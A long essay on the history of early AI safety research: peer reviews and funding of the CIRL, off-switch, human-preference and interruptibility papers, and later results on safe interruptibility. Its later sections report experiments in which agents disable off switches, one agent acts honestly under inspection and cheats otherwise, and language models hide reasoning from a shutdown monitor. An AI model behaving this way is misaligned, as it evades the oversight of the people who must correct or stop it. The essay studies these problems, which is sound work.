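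The CIRL paper gives equal weight to the near and distant future. One sentence pairs "long-term implications" for humanity with "short-term utility" for the design of usable systems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite Wiener and Bostrom but almost nothing else from the earlier literature on AI risk. They relate the paper to work on inverse reinforcement learning, optimal teaching and the economics of employment, and point out that misaligned incentives also occur between people.

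*The Off-Switch Game*, by the same four researchers, starts from "150-plus years of debate" about the risks of AI, including Turing's warning, and then turns to a current dispute. Some people had argued that an AI would have no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programmed it to preserve itself, and Omohundro had argued the opposite. The game is meant to replace such "informal arguments" with a decision problem that has a definite answer. A June 2017 version suggests that switching off an advanced AI may be no easier than beating DeepMind's AlphaGo at Go. The paper is explicitly about risk, but referees could still judge its answer as game theory.

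The preferences paper has two sentences on misalignment. They follow from its examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, tasks for which it is hard to write a reward function. Christiano and colleagues add that communicating people's real objectives to agents would be a significant step towards addressing concerns about misalignment. Removing the two sentences would not change the method or the experiments.

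### The reviews of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The only public reviews are of papers that NIPS accepted, and they come without scores, authors' replies or the area chairs' reasons for accepting them. Reviews from UAI and IJCAI are not public, nor are reviews of rejected papers, so outsiders cannot see how referees reacted to the opening of "The Off-Switch Game" or whether they rejected other papers as science fiction.

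The CIRL paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has four published reviews, although the conference sent most papers to six reviewers. All four reviewers rated their confidence as 2, which on the review form means having read everything and understood it "reasonably well".

The reviewers were lukewarm about the paper. Reviewer 3 thought the model was novel and possibly useful, but did not find the theory "particularly deep". Reviewer 2 liked the general framework and the insight it gives, but thought the theorems were straightforward and some of the proofs "a bit hand wavy". Reviewer 4 found the paper well written but doubted its technical quality and novelty. Reviewer 1 thought the work was novel and wanted an experiment with real data.

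Reviewer 3 thought the paper's value depended on how realistic and important the new model was. The reviewer asked for a motivating example well before page 6, and for real-world scenarios that the game would describe. The reviewer also couldn't tell what was happening in the grid experiment, or whether the robot was helping the human to navigate. The first page had already given reasons why the problem matters, including humanity's future and self-driving cars, but these evidently didn't convince the reviewer.

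Some of the technical objections were better than others:

- Reviewer 4 thought the proof of the first theorem wrong or unclear, because the robot has to "simulate" a coordinator whose actions include a rule for the human. But the robot only has to calculate the coordinator's instructions and carry out its own part, so the theorem stands, although the written proof is very brief.
- The same reviewer doubted that the assumption of expert demonstrations would hold in practice. The paper makes a similar complaint, since its third theorem shows that people may have good reason to violate the assumption. This is also the reviewer who rejected the written proof of that theorem.
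- Reviewer 2 found it strange that both players know the probability distribution over θ, and suggested treating it as the robot's initial belief. That is a natural reading, but the human must then know what the robot believes, or she can't predict what it will learn from her demonstration.
- Reviewer 2 also asked whether the instructive demonstrations did better only because each demonstration was a single path. This was a fair question, given how little one expert path reveals.
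- Reviewer 3 wanted more discussion of games with several equilibria of different value, a real problem, as the reversed code in the office example shows.

The abstract presents CIRL as a formal definition of "the value alignment problem". None of the four reviews uses that term or mentions Wiener, Bostrom or the future of AI. The reviewers discuss the paper as work on learning from demonstration and human-robot cooperation. Reviewer 3 comes closest to the larger theme, remarking that not all readers know the story of King Midas, which the paper uses to illustrate a badly stated wish.

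Readers interested in long-term safety saw the same paper differently. In a report on the conference, the Future of Life Institute listed CIRL among papers "relevant to long-term AI safety" and said it addressed value alignment. The institute also welcomed the amount of safety-related work at NIPS that year, and distinguished two meetings on near-term issues from a workshop that also covered long-term problems.

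An online version of the CIRL paper is probably close to what the referees read, since it still contains several slips that Reviewer 2 listed, such as "an POMDP". In this version, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that programming both players "may not be feasible in reality". In the proceedings, they changed this to "clearly infeasible". The proceedings version also adds a statistical analysis and a second experiment, and drops a claim that the advantage of teaching was especially large with ten features. The passages from Wiener appear at the beginning and end of both versions.

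### The preferences paper before and after review

Reviewer 1 gave the clearest endorsement of the preferences paper by Christiano and colleagues. The reviewer acknowledged that the paper had little theory and no guarantees, but recommended accepting it because the approach was interesting, the experiments were well conducted, and the problem of reinforcement learning with an unclear reward function was important. The reviewer also predicted that the paper would get a lot of attention.

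In a three-sentence review, Reviewer 2 called the method a trivial extension of earlier ones to larger problems. Reviewer 3 found the paper clear and technically sound but "rather incremental", and too close to Wirth's 2016 work. This reviewer didn't think that using a neural network for the policy and moving to robots and Atari games was enough of an algorithmic contribution.

Reviewer 1 also suspected that people judge a clip by what seems likely to happen next as well as by what happens in it. Ibarz and colleagues' annotators later did this when they preferred clips of promising exploration, which led to the "reward pits".

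Reviewer 3 had expected agents trained on synthetic comparisons to do strictly worse than agents trained on the true reward. Some did better, and the reviewer was not satisfied with the explanation that the learned reward was smoother.

Some differences between the June 2017 preprint and the published paper look like replies to these reviews. In the preprint, Christiano and colleagues gave only the explanation that Reviewer 3 rejected. They added two more for the conference, and may have done so in response to this review. Reviewer 1 had asked whether the two clips in a comparison start from the same state, and a new footnote says that they almost never do.

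The authors also shortened the introduction. They removed a diagram of the method and a list of four requirements, one of which was that people without expertise should be able to teach the agent. They kept both sentences on misalignment word for word. They could easily have dropped these sentences if they had thought them a liability, but no referee had complained about them, so the authors had little reason to reconsider them.

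### Inverse reward design and interruptibility with several agents

The safety researchers' own vocabulary appears only once in the reviews, in the third set. Reviewer 1 of the inverse reward design paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that it offers "useful new perspectives on the value alignment problem". The reviewer treats the term as the name of an established problem, without explaining or questioning it. The paper also uses the term, so the reviewer may have picked it up there.

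This reviewer recommended acceptance and particularly liked the discovery that a written reward function can be treated as a set of demonstrations. The reviewer mainly criticized the experiments for being toy problems, and wanted to see the method applied to a real task with a reward supplied by a person.

Reviewer 2 thought the topic "highly relevant" to the conference but feared "substantial confusion" at the core of the paper. The concern was about Z(w), which sums over all the reward functions the designer could have written. The reviewer had expected the sum in Bayes' rule, which covers everything the designer might have intended. After the authors' reply, the reviewer understood the section much better and changed the score "accordingly".

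Reviewer 3 thought the problem was relevant to the real world, but noted that the researchers had designed the test problems for their method and had used a risk-averse planner when comparing it with the literal robot. The reviewer also found the paper's illustration of reward hacking confusing and suggested a picture of a race track where an agent earns a high reward by cutting corners or driving over people. All three reviewers described the danger as a reward function that works in one setting but fails in another, and none extended this to machines that people can no longer control.

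The fourth paper with public reviews, *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extends Orseau and Armstrong's work to several agents that learn side by side. Its main example is a group of self-driving cars. Reviewer 3 said that the paper "tackles an important problem", credited the first paper on safe interruptibility with opening many avenues of research, and wanted the new one published. The reviewer also said they were not an expert in the area.

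The other two reviewers were more reserved. Reviewer 1 called the paper well motivated and mostly correct, but asked how its new definition relates to the original one and pointed to a missing condition in a proof. This reviewer also doubted that cars of different brands would tell each other about their interruptions, which the method requires. Reviewer 2 thought the setting "very limited". The analysis covers agents that keep a table of values, as in the corridor example, not the neural networks that most applications need. It also leaves out methods like Sarsa, and there were no experiments.

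All three reviewers treated safe interruptibility as an established research topic, one year after UAI published the first paper on it. They saw it as a question about learning. Reviewer 2, for example, summarised it as whether an algorithm can still learn the best policy despite repeated interruptions.

The most common complaint about the four papers is a lack of realistic tests. Reviewers made it about CIRL, inverse reward design and interruptibility with several agents, but not about the preferences paper, the only one with data from real people. They criticised that paper's novelty instead. Most of the comments on CIRL fall under one of the four headings of the 2016 review form. None of those headings required reviewers to mention the long term, so their silence about it is weak evidence of either sympathy or hostility.

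### Writing for referees or using familiar tools

The authors may have been worried about superintelligence and presented the worry in terms referees would accept, or they may have written about it in the language they used for all their work. The second explanation fits CIRL well. CIRL cites Russell's papers on inverse reinforcement learning from 1998 and 2000, Abbeel's 2004 work on apprenticeship learning, and Dragan's 2013 work on how a robot's movements can communicate its intentions. Whatever their reasons, one would expect these researchers to write about a game in which a robot infers a reward and a person moves so as to be understood.

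It also fits Orseau, who had already published on the limits of optimal learning, but it fits Armstrong less well. In 2010 Armstrong's example was a guard with a finger on a detonator. In the 2016 paper, Orseau and Armstrong describe this line of work as giving an agent "compensatory rewards" to remove the bias from a single interruption. That sounds like the same idea in new terms, but the problem had changed too. The guard faces an AI that foresees its destruction and plans against it, while the warehouse robot only learns from interruptions that have already happened. The new problem was easier to state as a theorem about known algorithms, but it left out the case that had originally worried Armstrong.

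However, referees can't have been the only reason for the plain language. Even when writing for its own supporters, MIRI announced the interruptibility paper as work on "error-tolerant agent designs", a phrase that would suit a paper on industrial control. The Future of Humanity Institute wrote about making AI safer and about "human or automatic overseers".

Leike's work changed even more than Armstrong's. In 2016 he published proofs about agents that no computer can run, and a year later he was training agents on Atari games. He took up the games after joining DeepMind, whose researchers had made them a standard test. They were already familiar to Shane Legg, another author of the preferences paper, who had co-written DeepMind's best-known Atari paper in 2015.

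Authors varied the emphasis with the audience, as OpenAI did in its announcement of the preferences paper and Evans and his co-authors did in their AAAI slides. Preprints are a poor test of whether authors toned down their concerns for referees. Nobody has to approve a preprint, but researchers usually post much the same text that they submit. The identical sentences in the two versions of the preferences paper therefore can't show what its authors would have written with no referees in mind.

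The most direct testimony comes from Hadfield-Menell, who told Filan that part of his motivation for CIRL, the limits of what a person can communicate to a robot, would not have got through peer review in 2015. So he adapted the paper to what he expected of referees. The idea he held back was a way of interpreting the game's equilibria, but he kept the warning about powerful machines with the wrong purpose in the first sentence of the introduction. A year later, he and the same co-authors gave such warnings even more space in "The Off-Switch Game".

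## The institutions, collaborations and money behind the papers

The author lists and acknowledgements in the proceedings show a small group of people who moved between each other's institutions, read each other's drafts and often shared donors. These donors included the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker created by the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell.

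### DeepMind's partners in Oxford and Canberra

Orseau worked at DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. Armstrong was the Alexander Tamas Fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, and MIRI also listed him as a research associate. Their paper on interruptibility mentions no grant. In it, they thank the investor Alexander Tamas and "many people" at FHI, MIRI and DeepMind. Orseau told FHI that the collaboration was one of the first steps towards AI safety research, and that the two organisations would certainly work together again. Leike was at FHI in mid-2016 and had moved to DeepMind by 2017.

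The corrupt reward paper built on older personal ties between DeepMind and the Australian National University in Canberra. Hutter had supervised Legg's doctorate in Switzerland, and later supervised Lattimore, Leike and Everitt in Canberra. His group also had contact with MIRI. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2016) reported that the group had released a paper based on results from a MIRIx workshop, one of the local meetings that MIRI supported. Krakovna, another DeepMind author, co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

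The paper on interruptibility with several agents came from EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, where El Mahdi El Mhamdi, Rachid Guerraoui and their two co-authors mainly studied distributed computing. They had no comparable ties to the safety institutes, and took up the problem after Orseau and Armstrong had published a definition to build on.

### The Berkeley group and its funders

By the time of the off-switch paper, Abbeel listed OpenAI and the International Computer Science Institute as affiliations alongside Berkeley. That paper and the one on CIRL both acknowledge support from the Future of Life Institute, the Berkeley Deep Drive Center and Berkeley's own Center for Human-Compatible AI. Each also names other sources:

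- Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on CIRL: the SIMPLEX programme of DARPA (the US military's research agency) and a Defense Sciences Office contract
- *The Off-Switch Game*: the Open Philanthropy Project and a Career award from the National Science Foundation (NSF)

Hadfield-Menell also had an NSF graduate fellowship. Berkeley Deep Drive works on self-driving cars, and the Defense Sciences Office is part of DARPA, so long-term safety donors were only part of the support listed in the acknowledgements. The acknowledgements don't include amounts or what each funder paid for.

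The same group wrote the papers on obedience and inverse reward design. Even Amin and colleagues' paper on repeated inverse reinforcement learning has a link to Berkeley through its co-author Satinder Singh of the University of Michigan. Open Philanthropy's grant record lists him among the new Berkeley centre's co-investigators and collaborators.

### Two companies and no outside funder

Christiano and colleagues name no outside funder in the preferences paper. Christiano and Amodei were at OpenAI, and Leike, Miljan Martic and Legg were at DeepMind. The remaining author, Tom Brown, gave only an email address. The group thanks both companies for encouraging the collaboration and names four of the contractors who compared the clips. Orseau, Krakovna and Evans, who between them co-wrote three of the other safety papers, were among those who read drafts.

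OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory about 18 months old when the preprint appeared. Musk was one of its founders and had been an early investor in DeepMind.

### The 2015 grant programme

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI and published an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial. Elon Musk then pledged $10 million for this research. Nearly 300 teams applied, and the institute chose 37 to receive about $7 million, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Its later record, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total as $6.5 million.

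Several people in this history received grants:

- Russell, $342,727 for work on value alignment
- Evans, $227,212 for inferring human values from imperfect behaviour
- Christiano, for systems that act as a human operator would have wanted without constant supervision
- Fallenstein at MIRI, for work that included better models of corrigible agents
- Daniel Weld, co-author of the 1994 paper on Asimov's law, for planning methods that recognise harmful side effects

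Bostrom received $1.5 million, the largest award, for a policy research centre. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes this as a £1 million grant shared between FHI and a Cambridge centre, for technical as well as policy research.

Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 in August 2015, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* (2015). It explained that Musk's money would not cover all the good proposals. It also wanted the field's first formal call for proposals to go well, so that academics who applied would not feel they had wasted their time. Dario Amodei, who later co-wrote the preferences paper, was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and helped review the first round of applications.

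The same account also covers the programme's weaknesses. The institute had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants withdrew. Open Philanthropy thought this might be one reason why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. But the most widely known paper of 2017, on human preferences, used deep learning and came from two companies.

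By the end of 2016 the grantees had published more than 40 academic works, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017). That count doesn't show how much of the research would have happened without the grants. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found other funding.

### Grants to Berkeley and OpenAI

Open Philanthropy made the next large grant, awarding Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to fund the Center for Human-Compatible AI, led by Russell. The grant was about 16 times the size of Russell's earlier one from the Future of Life Institute. The centre's notice is dated 29 August 2016 (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016). Russell's partners in the centre included Abbeel and Dragan.

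Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016* (2016) supports the grant by arguing that a well-funded centre at a major university would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and work on it, and would help establish the subject within machine learning. Open Philanthropy also knew of no mainstream academic of Russell's seniority who was more focused on the risks of advanced AI. When it made the grant, it forecast a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

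Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 to $2 million in its first year. The grant averaged $1.1 million a year, more than half of that amount. Russell's existing funds were smaller: about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce such a centre without substantial new money.

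In March 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years. Its main stated reason was the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who were both at OpenAI by then, were also its technical advisers.

### New money or established researchers

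The papers may have appeared in 2016 and 2017 because donors had begun to pay for such work. Another possibility is that researchers with strong reputations in AI had taken up the problem and would have published on it anyway. The dates help to separate these explanations:

| Date | Money | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Musk pledges $10 million | |
| July–August 2015 | The Future of Life Institute names 37 teams; Open Philanthropy adds $1.2 million | |
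| September 2015 | Most of the funded projects are due to have started | Submissions to AAAI 2016 close, including Evans and colleagues' paper |
| May 2016 | | UAI accepts the interruptibility paper |
| June 2016 | | CIRL preprint |
| August 2016 | $5.6 million for the Berkeley centre | |
| November 2016 | | Off-switch preprint |
| March 2017 | $30 million for OpenAI | |
| June 2017 | | Human preferences preprint |

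The grant for the Berkeley centre came too late to explain CIRL, whose preprint had appeared more than two months earlier. The paper's acknowledgement of the centre was probably added later. The off-switch preprint appeared less than three months after the grant, but its main result already existed by 30 September, a month after the award, when Kumar (2016) described it in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, an article for the Future of Life Institute. It is more plausible that the centre's money influenced the obedience and reward design papers of 2017.

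The 2015 grants fit the dates better, at least for CIRL. In the abstract of his project, which Kumar's article reproduces, Russell promised "a cooperative, game-theoretic extension of inverse reinforcement learning". This is a fair description of CIRL, written a year before the preprint, and it suggests that Russell had the central idea before he received the grant.

The money may still have mattered, because a call for proposals can prompt people to develop ideas they would otherwise have left alone. But Russell's interest predated the call. He had worked on inverse reinforcement learning since 1998, and in May 2014 he, Stephen Hawking and two other scientists warned in a newspaper article about the risks of superintelligent machines. The grant probably helped him build a research group around that concern. Kumar lists a spring 2016 graduate course on "Human-Compatible AI" among the project's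 activities. About 20 doctoral students and five undergraduates took part, and weekly meetings continued afterwards.

The grant to Evans cannot have paid for much of the research on biased agents before he and his co-authors submitted their paper, because AAAI's deadline fell in the month when most projects were due to start. The grant could still have supported revisions and later work.

Philanthropy explains even less about the interruptibility paper. Armstrong had been writing about how to make an AI indifferent to shutdown since 2010, but now he had a co-author at DeepMind who knew the theory of reinforcement learning. DeepMind's interest also went back years. Legg had discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded the company. Russell, by contrast, was a mainstream academic who came to the subject late. By 2016 DeepMind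 had Google's money and could hire people such as Orseau and Leike. This money was also new, but it came from a corporate budget rather than from donors worried about AI.

The grant to OpenAI preceded the preferences preprint by only three months, so it probably didn't start the project. Christiano's 2015 grant is a more likely influence, since he proposed to study how people could oversee systems in domains too complex for them to handle unaided. But his proposal was about predicting what an operator would do, and its public summary doesn't mention comparing video clips.

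Judging by these dates, established researchers and corporate salaries made most of the first papers possible, and the 2015 grants helped to a lesser extent. The large grants of 2016 and 2017 mostly paid to expand work already under way. The roles of researchers and grants also overlap, since Open Philanthropy chose Berkeley largely because of Russell, and he needed its money to open a centre.

### Institutions and authors by 2026

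Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) records that the Berkeley centre's main donor renewed its support with $11,955,246 over five years. The centre also worked with Oxford. Teams at Berkeley and Oxford's FHI jointly led the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's project on value alignment, according to the Leverhulme Centre's *Value Alignment Problem*.

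FHI closed in April 2024, although money wasn't the main problem. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) announced a donation of up to £13.3 million from Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, the largest in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. The faculty later stopped the institute from raising funds and hiring. MIRI shifted its focus from technical research to policy and public communication in 2024. OpenAI, a nonprofit when the preferences paper appeared, reorganised its business in 2025 as a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

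Many of the researchers moved to companies. Amodei and Brown left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021, with Amodei as chief executive. Leike joined them in 2024 after three years at OpenAI. Half of the preferences paper's six authors thus ended up at Anthropic, a competitor of the two companies that had sponsored the paper. Christiano founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center in 2021 and became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Everitt and Hutter both joined DeepMind, where Dragan later took charge of AI safety and alignment.

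Others stayed in universities or nonprofits. Hadfield-Menell became a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Evans (2025) says on his website that he directs Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley, and is affiliated with Russell's centre.

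## Later results on safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong proved their theorems for a single learning agent. In 2017 El Mhamdi and his co-authors at EPFL showed that their definition of safe interruptibility works poorly when several agents learn at the same time. Other researchers then tested interruptions on neural networks and identified which learning algorithms learn to get around an override and which do not.

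### Two cars on a narrow road

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* begins with two self-driving cars, Adam's in front and Bob's behind, on a road too narrow for overtaking. Each car earns reward for going fast and loses a little for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate, because the penalty for closeness is smaller than the reward it loses when Adam brakes. If it then snows, Adam can't slow down safely because Bob's car is too close. Bob has never interrupted his own car, so it learned to tailgate entirely from Adam's interruptions.

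The 2016 definition compares an agent with the best policy for its task. Bob's car has no best policy of its own, because the right way to drive depends on Adam's car, which is also learning. Nor can anyone count on a group of learners to settle into a Nash equilibrium. El Mhamdi and his co-authors therefore protected each step of learning instead of its end point. They call a group of agents dynamically safely interruptible if it meets two conditions:

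- The probability θ that a button press takes effect can rise to 1 while the agents still try every action in every state infinitely often.
- Given the agents' current estimates, the state and the action, the probability of each possible new estimate does not depend on θ.

This guarantee is weaker than the original one. Interruptions can still make the cars visit some states more often than others, and so make them more likely to reach one equilibrium when there are several. The definition only excludes equilibria that could not have arisen without interruptions.

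More agents also need more time to explore, because all of them may have to experiment at once. The theorem on exploration lets θ approach 1 at the rate 1/ᵐ√n for m agents after n visits to a state, and random actions become rarer at the same rate. This looks like a mistake, since for one agent both would shrink as 1/n, which is too fast for the proof. Using the 2m-th root of n instead fixes this and gives Orseau and Armstrong's schedule when m is 1. With constants of 1, a single car then ignores 1% of button presses after 10,000 visits, each of two cars ignores 10%, and each of ten cars ignores 63%. The researchers designed these rates for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and expected that practical systems could go faster.

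Whether the second condition holds depends on what each agent can observe. Joint action learners observe what every agent did and keep a table with an estimate for each combination of actions. El Mhamdi and his co-authors proved that these learners are dynamically safely interruptible if they explore enough and their update rule, like Q-learning's, does not depend on θ. But the tables grow quickly with the number of agents. Ten cars with five actions each have almost 10 million combinations in every state.

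The same conditions are not enough for independent learners, which see only their own actions. Suppose two agents, A and B, each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if they match. Interruptions force A to choose 0 and B to choose 1. B currently prefers 1 but picks at random 20% of the time. When A chooses 0, the two match with probability 0.1 × (1 − θ), where θ is the probability that B is interrupted. This is 10% without interruptions and 5% if θ is one half. A can't see B's interruptions, so it learns that 0 is a poor choice.

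In the EPFL remedy, each agent receives a signal after every step showing whether any agent was interrupted, so that all of them can discard that step. In *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, deleting data caused a bias because the agent lost every run that had led to the poor branch. In the EPFL method, a step's outcome doesn't affect whether the agents discard it. El Mhamdi and his co-authors proved that the remaining data then look as they would have without interruptions.

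Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, proposed to deceive the agent instead. When someone presses the button, the agent continues in a simulation and keeps collecting simulated reward, so it loses no reward from the interruption. This can work only as long as the agent doesn't notice the switch.

Three of the EPFL researchers later added an adversary who can put the agent in danger. *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) showed that designers can then raise the probability that the agent ends up with the optimal policy only by lowering the probability that it escapes the danger.

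### An off switch on a grid

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a DeepMind paper co-written by Orseau, included the first well-known test of safe interruptibility with neural networks. The paper presents a set of small grid maps, each built around one safety problem. In the off-switch map, an agent has to walk through a warehouse corridor to reach a goal. One square in the corridor stops the agent half the time and holds it there until the run ends. A button off the direct path disables this mechanism.

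The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step, and a run lasts at most 100 steps. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour to the button takes 14. The direct route earns 40 points when nobody stops the agent and −100 when somebody does, an average of −30 because the two outcomes are equally likely. The detour always earns 36, so an agent that maximises reward will press the button. The researchers wanted the agent to take the direct route, so they scored it with a hidden measure that counts only the runs without an interruption. On that measure, the direct route scores 40 and the detour 36. They acknowledged that the measure is imperfect, since an agent that knew in advance whether it would be stopped could defeat it.

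They trained two standard algorithms for a million steps each. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly towards more reward, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theorem would suggest. The researchers ran each algorithm 20 times and dropped the worst quarter of the runs because A2C's training was unstable. The results therefore describe training that went reasonably well.

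Rainbow behaved this way only after a small change to its code. When the agent tries to go left on the interruption square, the override moves it up, into a wall. The program has to record the result under "up". If it recorded the result under "left", the agent would learn that going left fails half the time and would again treat the interruption as part of the task.

Ignoring overrides has a drawback, which appears on another of the maps. An agent on its way to some gold can drink a flask of whisky for 5 extra points, after which 90% of its moves are random. Rainbow drank the whisky because it valued the flask as if it could follow a perfect policy afterwards, which a drunk agent can't do. When the researchers gave Rainbow a Sarsa update instead, it learned to avoid the flask.

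### Algorithms that ignore an override and algorithms that evade it

Leike and his co-authors attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about the best policy, as Q-learning does. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this distinction does not account for the difference. They extended an ordinary MDP with one function, which gives the probability that each action is carried out, given the state and the agent's whole policy. The function covers interruptions, as well as broken motors, forbidden actions and a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting the agent proceed.

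An agent can get around such a function in two ways. It can move to states where the override matters less, for example by hiding or disabling the switch, or it can shape its policy to avoid triggering the override, for example by looking harmless on inspection. Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning does neither. The same is true of "virtual Sarsa", which uses the update of Orseau and Armstrong's Safe-Sarsa, even though it learns about the policy it is following. Ordinary Sarsa has an incentive to move to states where the override matters less, and methods that search for the policy with the highest total reward have an incentive to do both. This largely settles the case of policy search, which Orseau and Armstrong had called doubtful in 2016.

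The main experiment gives an agent a choice between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality. The agent earns 0 points in the simulation or 2 in reality for completing the task honestly, and 1 or 3 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. If it chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would cheat there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. There is a 10% chance that the agent lands in the setting it didn't choose.

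Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 runs. The average rewards in the table follow from the rules of the game, and the last two columns come from simplified versions of the DeepMind maps.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat | −2.6 | No | Yes |
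| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Cheats | Tries to cheat | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Honest | Cheats | 2.7 | Yes | No |

Evolution strategies, a form of policy search, produced an agent that behaved well under inspection and cheated otherwise, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. An honest agent would have earned 1.8. Q-learning earned the least, because the supervisor caught it nearly every time and it never adapted. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning may still be the better choice, since its open cheating shows the supervisor that the reward is wrong.

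No algorithm in the table both leaves the off switch alone and refuses the whisky. The designer can get both behaviours by recording the agent's intended action for the whisky and its executed action for the off switch. But the designer must know beforehand which changes to its behaviour the agent should ignore and which it should avoid. The method also fails if the override depends on more of the agent's policy than the action it has just proposed, as it does with the supervisor.

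### Foresight and lost information

Yudkowsky's objection that an AI may foresee an interruption it has never experienced applies to all these results. Q-learning leaves the warehouse button alone because it has no model of the warehouse, only a table of values that the override doesn't distort. An agent that plans with a model that includes the square that stops it can compare −30 with 36 before it moves.

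The ideal agent of 2016 does plan with models, but they leave the interruptions out. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes this as a restriction to worlds whose description includes neither the agent nor the shutdown signal. Hudson's alternative allows the agent to know about both. It first gives the agent a free option to refuse a shutdown. It then pays the agent, for each action, what that action would have been worth if the agent had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. In the warehouse, with a bonus of 1:

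- Direct route, refusing: 40
- Direct route, accepting: 40 + 1 = 41
- Detour to the button, accepting: 36 + 1 = 37

The agent takes the direct route and accepts the shutdown because it receives this reward at once and gives no weight to anything later. Hudson found that the method worked in a small grid world. Describing such a goal in a prompt also greatly reduced how often language models disguised their reasoning from a monitor that could have them shut down.

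The method requires an estimate of what each action is worth to an agent that refuses interruption. Learning this by trial and error means letting an agent refuse, which is safe only in a simulation. The compensating reward also gives the agent no reason to leave the switch alone if it loses nothing by disabling it.

An agent that is indifferent to its off switch can still be hard to control. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) treats interruptibility as a variant of utility indifference. Soares and colleagues had shown that an indifferent agent need not keep its shutdown equipment working, and it also need not make sure that people have the facts they need. Carey and Everitt instead propose three requirements: the agent obeys a request to shut down, it ensures that people make the request whenever letting it continue would do more harm than stopping it, and it can always stop without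 causing harm. The third requirement excludes an agent that makes itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt proved that an agent that meets all three does no harm on average. But they knew of no algorithm that gives an agent a reason to accept correction across all the plausible toy examples, and the second requirement depends on people as much as on the agent.

The proofs also remain far from practical systems. Those of Langlois and Everitt, like the earlier ones for Q-learning and Sarsa, apply to agents that store what they learn in a table and keep learning forever. El Mhamdi and his co-authors feared that a neural network might overfit to the states into which interruptions push it, and suggested training it more often on experience from long uninterrupted stretches. The Rainbow result is encouraging, but it comes from one small map and a small network. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking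 in artificial agents* (2024) instead starts with an agent known to be safe and examines whether it stays safe in a new setting. Its lenient definition of shutdown allows an agent to resist for a while as long as it shuts down later.

A robot that ignores interruptions also misses evidence they could provide that its reward is faulty. Armstrong partly addressed this problem in *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents*, a post he wrote while the 2016 paper was under review. He called interruptibility "safe policy change" and corrigibility "safe value change". On this view, an interruption only has to stop the robot, and people correct its goals separately. That is reasonable only if someone reads the record of interruptions and fixes the reward.

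### Whether the result carries over to language models

Many AI agents are now language models connected to a program that runs their commands. Researchers still use the word "interruptibility", but often with a different meaning. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites Orseau and Armstrong in support of standard mechanisms for authorised people to stop an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for controls that let operators pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent cannot tamper with. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) examines whether a model still answers well if someone cuts its reasoning short or changes the question halfway.

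The first two meanings depend heavily on engineering. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that a model's output becomes an action only when the surrounding program executes it, so a model that writes a refusal hasn't yet resisted anything. But an agent with broad permissions may be able to change the program that is supposed to stop it, and in that case what the model has learned about being stopped matters too.

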